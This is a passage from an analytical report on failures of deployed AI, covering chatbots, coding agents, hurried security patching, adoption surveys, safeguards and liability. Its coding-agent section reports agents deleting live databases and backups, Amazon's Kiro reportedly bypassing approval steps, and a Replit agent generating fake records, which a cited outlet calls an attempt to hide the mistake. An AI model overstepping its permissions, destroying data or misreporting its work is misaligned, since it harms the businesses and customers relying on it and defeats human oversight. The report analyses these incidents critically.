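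The case provides no evidence about competition, because the tribunal did not need to ask when or why Air Canada had introduced the chatbot. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been an older type that selects from prepared replies. The case is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI.

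The Air Canada ruling remains legally significant. Sookman (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' automated tools. Small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, but a company that deploys a chatbot would be unwise to rely on Air Canada's defense now. The order only required the airline to pay money, not to test its chatbot or publish how often it is wrong, so it gives passengers in late 2026 no assurance that the answers have improved.

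### Why worse service is hard to see

Few people would pursue an airline for fifteen months over $650, and many would never learn that the answer they got was wrong. A company that measures harm by counting complaints will therefore miss most of it, and its other measures can improve while service gets worse.

Suppose 1,000 customers a month call a pizzeria about mistakes in their orders. Employees solve 900 of these problems on the first call, and the other 100 customers call back. The owner then installs an AI telephone assistant, which solves 700. Of the 300 customers it fails, 60 call back and 240 order elsewhere next time. Calls are shorter, the owner spends less on wages, and repeat calls have fallen by 40 percent, but three times as many customers end their first call without a solution.

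Klarna's 25 percent drop in repeat inquiries could also reflect customers giving up. Satisfaction scores equal to those of human agents count against that, but customers who gave up may not answer the survey. Commonwealth Bank (2024) credited AI messaging with helping to cut call center waiting times by 40 percent in a year. Shorter waits benefit callers, but waiting times don't measure whether the people who sent a message instead got what they needed.

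Bad service hurts the customers themselves, so competition should discourage it more reliably than it discourages dirty exhaust. But people usually choose a bank or an airline before they need its help, and can't easily compare how well each company handles problems. Companies may also lose customers long after they start saving on wages, when managers can blame the loss on something else.

A company could find out more by sending a random sample of customers to human staff and asking everyone a month later whether the problem was solved. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both had enough customers to do this cheaply.

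### Deployments that have worked, and better models

Some companies have used AI to help their customer service staff rather than replace them. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, and now they type a request. Overall handling time fell by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). This figure measures speed and has the limits described above, but an adviser who knows the products is well placed to notice when the AI gets something wrong.

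Commonwealth Bank's newer system also seems to work reasonably well. According to a Microsoft case study, it resolved about 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 without the customer having to go elsewhere. The case study is partly an advertisement, and it doesn't explain how the bank distinguishes customers who got an answer from those who stopped replying. Still, the design is sensible. Fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and the system passes the whole conversation to a person when a customer's language suggests distress.

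Better models have probably made wrong answers like Air Canada's less common, but without a comparable figure from 2024, it is unclear how much of the bank's result comes from the models and how much from the rules about when to involve a person. The bank's mistake in 2025 was to cut jobs before checking how many calls its staff still had to answer, and a better voice bot would not have prevented that.

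## AI coding agents and software failures in 2025 and 2026

A coding agent, which is an AI agent that writes and runs software, can delete all of a company's records with one command, whereas a faulty customer service bot usually misinforms one person at a time. Agents did roughly this to several small operators in 2025 and 2026. Amazon has disputed reports that AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of its outages. Some evidence suggests that fear of missing out hurried firms into using these tools, but very little of it concerns a particular rival. When systems failed at American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026, the pressure to hurry seems to have come from attackers.

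### How an agent reaches a live system

A language model only produces text. A coding agent adds a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. The commands usually run with the permissions of the developer who started the agent, so the agent can delete the company's customer records if the developer can delete them from her laptop.

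Permissions often take the form of access tokens, long strings of characters that a hosting company accepts in place of a password. A token works for anyone who presents it. Developers keep tokens in files so that their programs can use them, and an agent searching a folder for something else may find one.

Suppose a pizzeria owner asks an agent to clear the practice orders out of a test copy of her ordering system. The command that would delete her real orders differs only in the name of the database. An employee about to delete the real orders by mistake might recognize some customers' names and stop. An agent can send the command and confirm it before the owner has read either message. She can then get the orders back only if she has a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

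*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live website, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division, and wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent carry out the changes from start to finish.

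Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts. Some developers prefer to let it run with fewer interruptions because every approval takes time and accidents are very rare. But an approval step is a poor safeguard if people switch it off when they are busy.

### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was publicly documenting an experiment with Replit, a tool that builds software from instructions in ordinary English. The short account in The Stack, a technology publication, supports the following reconstruction:

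1. Lemkin's agent had access to a live production database. A separate test database would have limited the damage to practice data.
2. A code freeze was in force, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the software. Nothing in the database enforced the freeze, since the agent could still write to it. Read-only access would have turned the instruction into a real barrier.
3. The agent wrongly triggered a command that wiped the database. No person had to approve the deletion first.
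4. The agent also generated fake user records. An independent log that the agent couldn't edit would have shown which records were real.
5. Lemkin restored the data from older backups within a couple of hours. This margin existed and worked, although he had to do it by hand because there was no tool for undoing only what the agent had done.

The Stack describes the fake records as an attempt to hide the mistake. Whatever their cause, they make the accident more worrying than a deletion alone, because an owner notices an empty database sooner than one full of plausible names. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and called the incident "unacceptable".

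The consequences were worse at PocketOS, a small company whose software rental businesses use to manage their bookings. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so its details deserve some caution. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it was doing a routine job on a test system:

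1. Someone had left an access token where the agent could find it. Keeping live tokens out of the test system would have ended the story here.
2. The token was powerful enough to delete the live database. A token limited to one small task would have been useless for this.
3. The agent misinterpreted its task and used the token. Neither a person nor a program checked which system the command would affect.
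4. The deletion took nine seconds. If the host had kept deleted data for a few days before erasing it, PocketOS could have changed its mind.
5. The backups disappeared along with the database. A copy in another account, which the same token couldn't open, would have survived.

PocketOS was down for 30 hours and lost a significant amount of data. Much of the harm fell on its customers, rental businesses that lost reservations and customer records but had never chosen to use a coding agent. Those businesses would have had trouble deciding whom to blame, because PocketOS deployed the agent, a second company made the tool, a third made the model, and the token and backups were part of an ordinary hosting arrangement.

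The two accidents began in much the same way, but their outcomes differed mostly because of the backups. Suppose a separate copy would have cost PocketOS $500 a year and the accident cost it $50,000. By Hand's rule, the copy was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a loss it would prevent was above 1 percent. Careless employees and broken disks also destroy databases, so a company could have estimated a chance that high without foreseeing anything about AI. PocketOS also had a warning that Lemkin lacked, because his accident had been public for nine months.

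In both cases, it was premature to let an agent work without these precautions where it could reach a live database. There is no sign that competition had much to do with either case, since Lemkin was running an experiment and the job at PocketOS was routine.

### Two accounts of the Amazon outages

Amazon is a harder case because it has thousands of engineers and long experience of running large systems, and it sells its own coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, failed in China for 13 hours. In March 2026, a series of outages affected Amazon's shopping website and app.

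The Financial Times reported that the December outage came after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to The Stack, Kiro bypassed approval steps, wiped a production environment and began recreating it. In March the Financial Times and CNBC saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC added that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before managers were due to discuss the outages. Amazon also reportedly began requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes by less experienced staff.

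Amazon attributes the December outage to user error, saying an engineer had given Kiro overly broad permissions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the March meeting was a regular weekly one. Amazon has also said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that a user error, not AI, caused it. It said its systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have".

The accounts of the December incident differ less than they seem to. An engineer made an error by giving the agent too much access, and the agent then did the damage. Amazon has a commercial reason to emphasize the engineer's error, but that explanation is also more useful for preventing a repeat. A company can quickly narrow an agent's permissions, but it can't easily stop a model from misjudging things.

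One account of the March events describes a trend to which AI contributed, while the other describes a single incident in which AI was involved but did no harm. An internal document written before the story became public is usually better evidence than a later press statement, but someone may have removed the phrase from the draft because it was wrong. Without the engineers' reports on each outage, outsiders can't tell which account is right. If reports of the senior review are accurate, it suggests that managers thought AI-assisted changes needed more checking, whatever they believed about these failures.

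Amazon conceded in its statement that one team's error spread further than it should have, which would mean that a limit on how far a change could spread was missing or too weak. Knight Capital lacked such a limit when its trading software failed in 2012, and that failure did not involve AI.

### Defects in AI-written code

Several organizations have tried to measure how often AI-written code is faulty, which accidents with agents don't show. Nolan reports results from Fastly, a cloud company; CodeRabbit, which sells code review; Apiiro, a security firm; and METR, which evaluates AI models. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a later survey by Undo, which sells debugging software.

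| Publisher | Date | Latest models it could cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastly | July 2025 | Mid-2025 | Nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it saved, against 17% of junior ones |
| CodeRabbit | December 2025 | Late 2025 | About 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code, across 470 proposed changes to open-source programs |
| Apiiro | By March 2026 | Early 2026 | Roughly ten times as many security issues from developers using AI |
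| METR | By March 2026 | Early 2026 | Human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a leading coding test |
| Undo | July–August 2026 | Mid-2026 | 81% of 300 engineering leaders reported a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months |

Four of the five publishers are companies with products to sell, and three of them, CodeRabbit, Apiiro and Undo, sell remedies for the problem they measured. METR's result is the most trustworthy of the five because METR has no such product, but code that a reviewer rejects for poor quality might still run without causing an outage.

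CodeRabbit's comparison is the closest to a defect rate. It counts problems in proposed changes, which colleagues normally review before they become part of a program, so a good reviewer would have caught many of the problems. The total also depends on the number of changes. If a team doubles its output with AI and each change has 1.7 times as many problems, its reviewers face 3.4 times as many problems. Apiiro's figure compares developers, so it may partly reflect that those with AI tend to write more code.

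Undo's 81 percent sounds alarming but reveals little about quality. Suppose AI wrote a third of a company's code and the company had four production incidents in six months. Even if AI's code were exactly as reliable as everyone else's, the chance that at least one of the four involved it would be

1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 80 percent

Undo's survey did not ask how many incidents came from human-written code. Its other results are more informative because they don't depend on that comparison. The leaders estimated that 35 percent of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and 93 percent said that an AI hallucination had at some point led to a wrong diagnosis of a fault. Wrong diagnoses could matter a good deal during an outage, since Knight's staff made its accident worse by acting on one. These are managers' impressions, though, and Undo chose companies with large,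 complicated programs, where such trouble is most likely.

AI-written code probably had more defects than human-written code through 2025, and the best available comparison found a modest difference. Models have improved since then, so the difference may have shrunk or disappeared by late 2026. A change that nobody on the team understands would still be a problem, because somebody has to repair it when it fails.

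### Whether rivals hurried the engineers

Nolan attributes part of the problem to executives' fear of missing out. Engineers at AI companies have described enormous gains in productivity, and managers elsewhere want the same. The head of Claude Code said he hadn't written a line of code in months, and Anthropic told Nolan that AI generated between 70 and 90 percent of its code. A co-chief executive of Spotify said its best developers had not written any code since December.

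This resembles a kind of imitation that Lieberman and Asaba describe, in which firms follow others they believe are better informed. AI companies know more about coding agents than a bank or a retailer does, so following them isn't foolish. But Anthropic also sells the tool it praises, and its experience may not carry over to a company whose programs are decades old. David Loker of CodeRabbit pointed out that old code tends to have little documentation for an AI to search, so the AI is more likely to break something undocumented.

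Firms pass this pressure on to engineers by demanding more output. According to Nolan, companies have pushed them to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight. An anonymous Amazon engineer told her that people come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Managers can check every week whether engineers are meeting a target for AI use or for the number of features shipped. Loker noted that later effects, such as bugs and time spent cleaning up, are much harder to trace. Under such targets, engineers therefore get credit for the part of the work that AI speeds up but not for careful review.

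Reviewing is also increasingly done by the highest-paid engineers. An engineer at a London software company said that the time saved by having lower-paid staff write code with AI was lost when someone senior had to fix it. Amazon's reported remedy also takes up senior engineers' time. They are better at spotting errors, but a rule that sends them every AI-assisted change may give them so many to review that they start to skim.

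The evidence makes a fair case that managers were afraid of falling behind, but it is weaker than the case against Boeing, which had lost part of a named customer's business to a named aircraft. Neither Nolan nor The Stack reports a manager who dropped a review or a backup because of what a competitor was doing. Most of the firms gave up some review, but they don't seem to have gained much from it. In Undo's survey, 79 percent of engineering leaders said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, and developers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging, compared with 9.8 producing code. Bain & Company, a consulting firm, had found in September 2025 that the savings from AI programming were modest.

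### The outages of November 2026

AI also finds faults in existing software much faster than people can repair them. According to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of America disclosed in October 2026 that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. A patch, a small change that closes a security hole, can itself break something, especially in an old system that nobody fully understands.

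On Monday, November 16, a failure at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments for its customers and for people at other banks sending them money. The next day, a classified network at the NSA went offline. These failures came within days of a Microsoft outage and a halt to flights across the United States, so many people suspected an attack.

The first explanations from JPMorgan and the NSA were brief and did not mention AI. JPMorgan said the cause was a software bug in on-premises hardware, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). The NSA reported a temporary problem during "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important systems had kept working.

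People in Congress linked the NSA and banking outages to AI. Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, quote Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as saying that AI was finding vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and organizations were under enormous pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once". A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches had caused both the NSA failure and the banking outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes a congressional official as saying they were pushing through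 more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

In the latest official account of the cause, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on November 18 that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He also said that the rate of patching was rising because of advances in computing (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The FBI's deputy director said that his agents had found no sign of malicious activity in any of the incidents. Two days later, PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026) reported that President Trump had replaced the country's top cybersecurity official, which is a political consequence of the failures and not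 evidence of their cause.

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, has since gone further than Clayton did. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on November 24 he attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time security patching prompted by AI. This is the best evidence so far for the patching explanation, because Moynihan spoke under his own name about his own industry. But he had some reason to prefer this explanation, since outages caused by protecting customers make a bank look better than outages caused by carelessness.

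It is reasonably well established that nobody attacked these systems, that the NSA's network failed during maintenance, and that hurried patches caused at least some of the trouble at banks. Nobody has shown publicly that a patch caused JPMorgan's bug, though one could have. Nor has anyone shown publicly that the NSA was repairing a flaw that AI had found. The halt to flights probably doesn't belong in the same group. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reports the Federal Aviation Administration's preliminary finding that a flood of data had overwhelmed its network. One of the two likely sources of the data was a site where a contractor had been installing a new router.

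Competitive pressure does little to explain this hurried patching. A bank that patches a week after its rivals doesn't lose customers because of the delay, but it does risk a break-in, and criminals and foreign governments decide how soon that might happen. Being slower than other banks could still matter, because attackers may go for the easiest target, but the banks would then be competing to avoid being robbed rather than to win customers. The NSA has no commercial rivals, so if hurried patching did bring down its network, the same accident can happen without competition for customers.

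Whether the banks patched too fast is hard to judge, because waiting is also dangerous. Suppose each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an outage costs a bank $5 million, and a week of testing would catch four fifths of the bad patches. Testing would then save an average of $4,000 per patch. If a break-in costs $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in through the unpatched hole during that week is below 1 in 25,000. For a serious flaw that attackers can also find with AI, the bank should probably patch at once.

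If the number of patches rises from 10 a month to 1,000, the chance of at least one outage in a month goes from 1 percent to 63 percent, even though no single patch has become more dangerous and every decision to hurry may have been correct. So an outage during a rush of patching isn't good evidence that anyone was reckless. The calculation doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the patch that failed when many are installed together. The bank's $5 million also leaves out the trouble at other banks, whose customers couldn't complete their payments to Chase.

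Specialists disagree about how much blame the organizations deserve. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not which other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared them to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He admitted that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Both can be right, since a bank that has to install a patch today may still be able to test it on a few machines for an hour first and have a way to remove it.

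In response, Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, proposed talking to companies about warning their customers before an upgrade, but stressed that he wasn't pressuring them to do it. A warning would let people make a payment a day early, but it wouldn't give engineers more time to test. Steinhauer expects the number of newly discovered flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying software. If he is right, this pressure to rush will ease without intervention, provided that AI doesn't add new flaws to the code as quickly as it finds the old ones.

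## What companies adopting AI report about pressure and safeguards

About a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, mostly for a few tasks, and far fewer let AI agents change live systems without a person's approval. Many executives say they fear falling behind, and an experiment in 12 European countries found that firms plan to invest more in AI when they learn how many competitors already have. Surveys of safeguards report serious gaps, although several of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. When a deployed system fails, the company that deployed it usually bears the first losses.

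### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

The best American figures come from a survey the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results, 25.0 percent of workplaces used AI and 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months. The share using it had stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Large firms are well ahead of small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

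Changes in the question make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was the new name for AI. The 25 percent figure was probably collected using the new wording, which may have puzzled some respondents.

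About 20 percent of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Britain's Office for National Statistics put the figure for British firms of that size at about 35 percent in June 2026, up from 12 percent in late 2023.

Other surveys find much higher AI use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on McKinsey's survey, found that nearly nine in ten respondents' organizations did. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of McKinsey's respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American businesses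 are tiny. A survey of big companies will find more AI use even if everyone answers accurately. One weakness of the Census survey is that only about 10 percent of businesses answered when it asked detailed questions about AI.

Survey answers suggest that most companies' use of AI is limited. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in only one to three business functions, and that two thirds used it solely to help people with tasks. They also found that 18 percent of firms used AI, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. In Britain, only 10 percent of the firms that used AI told the ONS that they used it extensively.

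Agents are less common still. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that about 15 percent of businesses used AI and 7 percent of those had agents, or roughly one business in a hundred overall. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, however, 40 percent of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents beyond the pilot stage, up from 27 percent a year before. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

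It is harder to say how many of these agents act alone. In a survey of 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, more than half said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval (Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But the survey covered everything from chatbots to sales forecasting programs, and a tool that sorts invoices by itself would count. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a lower figure for a narrower question, with 27 percent of 140 respondents already letting some low-risk agents change production systems without human review. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a report in which almost 60 percent of 500 large firms said even their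 most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks.

Perhaps a quarter of large, technically minded companies let an agent alter a live system on its own, and the share among all businesses must be very small. Accidents like the one at PocketOS could become more common simply because more firms give agents that permission.

### Whether firms adopt AI because rivals do

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) asked 640 chief executives which statement best described how they felt about investing in AI. In Britain, 26 percent chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 23 percent in the United States, 8 percent in Greater China and 3 percent in India. In every region, more were confident that AI would pay off than felt pressured, from 44 percent in Britain to 76 percent in India.

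These figures are much lower than the roughly two thirds of chief executives who reported similar fears in the surveys by Cisco and in APMdigest's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles*. Much of the difference arises because BCG's respondents had to choose the statement that fit best, while the other surveys asked whether people shared a particular worry. A chief executive can expect AI to benefit the company and also worry about a competitor. Fear of falling behind is probably common, but it is seldom executives' main feeling about AI.

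Half of the chief executives BCG surveyed believed their jobs depended on getting AI right by the end of 2026. An executive who expects the board to ask about AI has a reason to hurry even if the company isn't about to lose customers. British firms most often give greater efficiency as their reason for adopting AI, according to the ONS.

Firms that rush to adopt AI to save on wages may also expect too much from it. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14 percent said it had. Commonwealth Bank made the same error with the 45 job cuts it later reversed.

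Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran an experiment to test whether firms copy each other. They asked firms to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy, then told a random half the true figures, which were far higher than the guesses. These firms came to expect more of their competitors to invest in future, and became more likely to plan an investment themselves. When the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest rose by one percentage point, the firm's own expected rate of investment rose by about 0.57 points.

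UCLA Anderson Review reports that news about foreign competitors had no such effect, even when those firms competed for the same customers. This makes the motive hard to identify, because a firm that fears losing customers should also worry about foreign rivals that sell to those customers. Perhaps managers treat domestic firms as a better guide to whether AI is worth buying, since those firms have similar employees and follow the same laws. In Lieberman and Asaba's terms, the managers would then be imitating better-informed firms, not responding to competitive pressure.

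The experiment also measured plans to invest rather than early product launches or skipped tests. The result may not hold everywhere. A similar experiment with around 3,000 Italian firms found that information about competitors increased plans to buy robots but had no significant effect on plans for AI, though it could not rule out a modest one.

Accurate information about rivals can increase competitive pressure. The European firms underestimated how many of their rivals had invested, and accurate information made them want to invest more. By contrast, the biologists in Hill and Stein's survey overestimated the penalty for coming second, so better information might have calmed them.

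The survey of 3,600 managers comes closest to connecting competition with safeguards. In it, 87 percent said AI projects needed faster authorization for their company to stay competitive. Of those, 91 percent also said their company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective. Pogorelec sees a contradiction, because the managers who want faster approval don't trust the existing process. But a manager who waits two months for a cursory committee review could reasonably want both. Strong governance and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45 percent of respondents, and deploying AI as quickly as possible was for 26 percent.

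### What firms say about their safeguards

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the fourth survey in the table, which was run for a security company.

| Reported by | Date | Respondents | Sponsor or publisher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb | August 2026 survey | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | VentureBeat, a technology news site | Of those with agents, 56% allow some unreviewed production changes or plan to within a year, against 75% in July |
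| Pogorelec | Published November 2026 | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Sponsor not named, but the article quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy | 87% want a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |
| Business Standard | Published September 2026 | 500 large firms | Infosys, which sells IT services, and HfS Research | 12% are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data |
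| Mascellino | Published September 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence Security | 65% have seen agents act outside their intended scope |

The share of respondents who said yes in VentureBeat's surveys fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. This may reflect a sudden loss of trust in agents, but the two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. Plumb notes that people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44 percent of respondents in July and 53 percent in August. That change can't explain the fall, because these buyers were the group most likely to say yes. In July 88 percent of them did, which implies about 65 percent among everyone else. If both groups had answered the same way in August, the larger share of buyers would have raised the overall figure to about 77 percent.

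The share of survey respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing AI rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month, which is more suspicious. That many companies are unlikely to have adopted the same tools within weeks, so the August respondents probably came from different kinds of companies than the earlier ones.

A change in the mix of companies surveyed can produce an apparent trend even when no company has changed its mind. Suppose 90 percent of companies that are enthusiastic about agents would answer yes to a question, as would 40 percent of wary ones. If 70 percent of the sample are enthusiasts, 75 percent of all respondents will answer yes. If only 32 percent of the next sample are enthusiasts, the result will fall to 56 percent.

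Among companies with agents, the share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent, which Plumb describes as statistically significant. But a significance test accounts for chance in drawing a random sample, not for differences in who chooses to answer. Asking the same people twice would be more convincing. McKinsey had 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and their answers about AI and jobs matched those of the full sample.

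The 56 percent also combines two groups. Among companies with agents, 32 percent already let them make changes without review, and 24 percent were working toward it. A company in the second group that drops its plan has become more cautious, but it hasn't removed any agent's permissions.

The 65 percent in Cequence's survey needs a different kind of caution because it covers any out-of-scope action, whether an agent read one folder too many or deleted a database. Only 29 percent of firms reported a measurable effect. Many of the firms also run dozens of agents, so, as with Undo's survey of coding incidents, most can report at least one problem even if each agent rarely acts out of scope.

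The survey's figures on control are more informative. Of the respondents, 32.2 percent could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5 percent needed hours and manual work. By comparison, the out-of-scope action by PocketOS's agent took nine seconds. Nearly half lacked a reliable list of their agents, and 46 percent couldn't easily produce a full record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days. Although 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, only 32.7 percent gave agents the minimum access their work required. This mismatch is harder to dismiss than the headline because people seldom exaggerate their own failings.

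Testing before release also misses some failures. In VentureBeat's survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that at least one agent or feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. This figure doesn't show that the tests are bad, because it doesn't include how many other features passed and worked.

Vendor surveys tend to find problems even when the vendors are honest. When a security company asks about security, the people most willing to answer are often those who already worry about it. Questions such as whether controls could be better invite a yes. The sponsor then puts the most alarming answer in the headline, because alarmed readers may buy something. Findings of caution can also suit a seller. Infosys and HfS blamed the slow adoption of agents partly on poor governance, which companies can pay Infosys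 to improve.

Missing comparisons are a more basic problem. In Vanson Bourne's survey of 3,600 managers, 46 percent of companies that had deployed AI quickly reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Without the same figure for companies that deployed it slowly, nobody can tell whether speed contributed to these problems.

### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on deployers, but most of them apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or judging whether someone should get a loan. A deployer of such a system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December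 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

The timing matters less for ordinary customer service bots and coding agents, which the Act doesn't normally class as high-risk. A more general duty to make sure staff understand the AI they work with took effect in February 2025.

The United States has no comparable federal law, so companies that deploy AI mostly answer to their own industry's regulators. In June 2023, federal bank regulators told banks that hiring an outside supplier does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and legally, so a bank can't excuse a failure by blaming the company that built its AI. In health care, a 2024 federal rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from software used in decisions about patients. The rule doesn't address tools that are equally inaccurate for everyone.

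### Who pays when a deployed system fails

Customers usually have their contract with the deployer, so it is the obvious company for them to pursue. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer, regardless of who had built the chatbot. The deployer can try to recover the money from its supplier or insurer, but may not get much from either.

AI vendors' standard terms commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. They also tend to disclaim any promise that the output is accurate. Many vendors agree to defend business customers, such as publishers, against copyright claims, but this does not help a company that has lost its database. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

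Suppose a pizzeria pays $100 a month for an AI assistant that takes telephone orders. The assistant wrongly tells a caller that a pizza contains no nuts, and the caller is hospitalized and wins $200,000 from the pizzeria. Under a standard liability cap of twelve months' fees, the vendor would owe the owner at most $1,200. She would have to pay the other $198,800 herself or claim it from her insurer.

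Her insurance may not cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses are optional, so two pizzerias with similar policies may have different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, the kind of cover Ed Husic questioned in Australia's parliament. An exclusion doesn't reduce what a deployer owes, but if a small company can't pay, the injured person bears the loss.

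A revised EU directive, which member countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Someone harmed by defective AI will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and not for damage to property used solely for business, so the directive would not have helped the rental companies that used PocketOS. They would have had to rely on their contracts with PocketOS.

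## When harm led to correction and when it did not

Compensating an injured customer doesn't protect the next one unless someone also makes a lasting change. In the six cases, firms usually repaired whatever had failed, sometimes within weeks. They less often changed the practices that led to the failure. Lawmakers and regulators took years to change the rules, if they changed them at all.

The times in the table run from the first harm, and the last column gives the position in December 2026.

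| Case | Source of haste (strength of evidence) | Missing margin | Who bore the harm | Time to recognition | Time to correction | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Exchange's opening date, rivalry for orders (weak) | Second check of servers, automatic halt | Knight's shareholders, some other traders | Minutes | Unclear at the firm; 27 months for exchanges' rules | New controls, by the merged firm's account; rules that omit most brokers |
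| Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus's new jet (strong for the type of aircraft and training, weak for the single sensor) | Comparison with the second sensor | 346 people killed and their families; Boeing and airlines | About a week for the fault | 25 months | New software, simulator training, most of the 2020 law |
| Hospital records | Subsidy deadlines (strong), race among vendors (moderate) | Realistic tests, emergency exceptions | Patients | Up to three years in Pittsburgh, often never elsewhere | About a year in Seattle; nearly eight years for a ban on gag clauses | Better rollouts at some hospitals; the ban |
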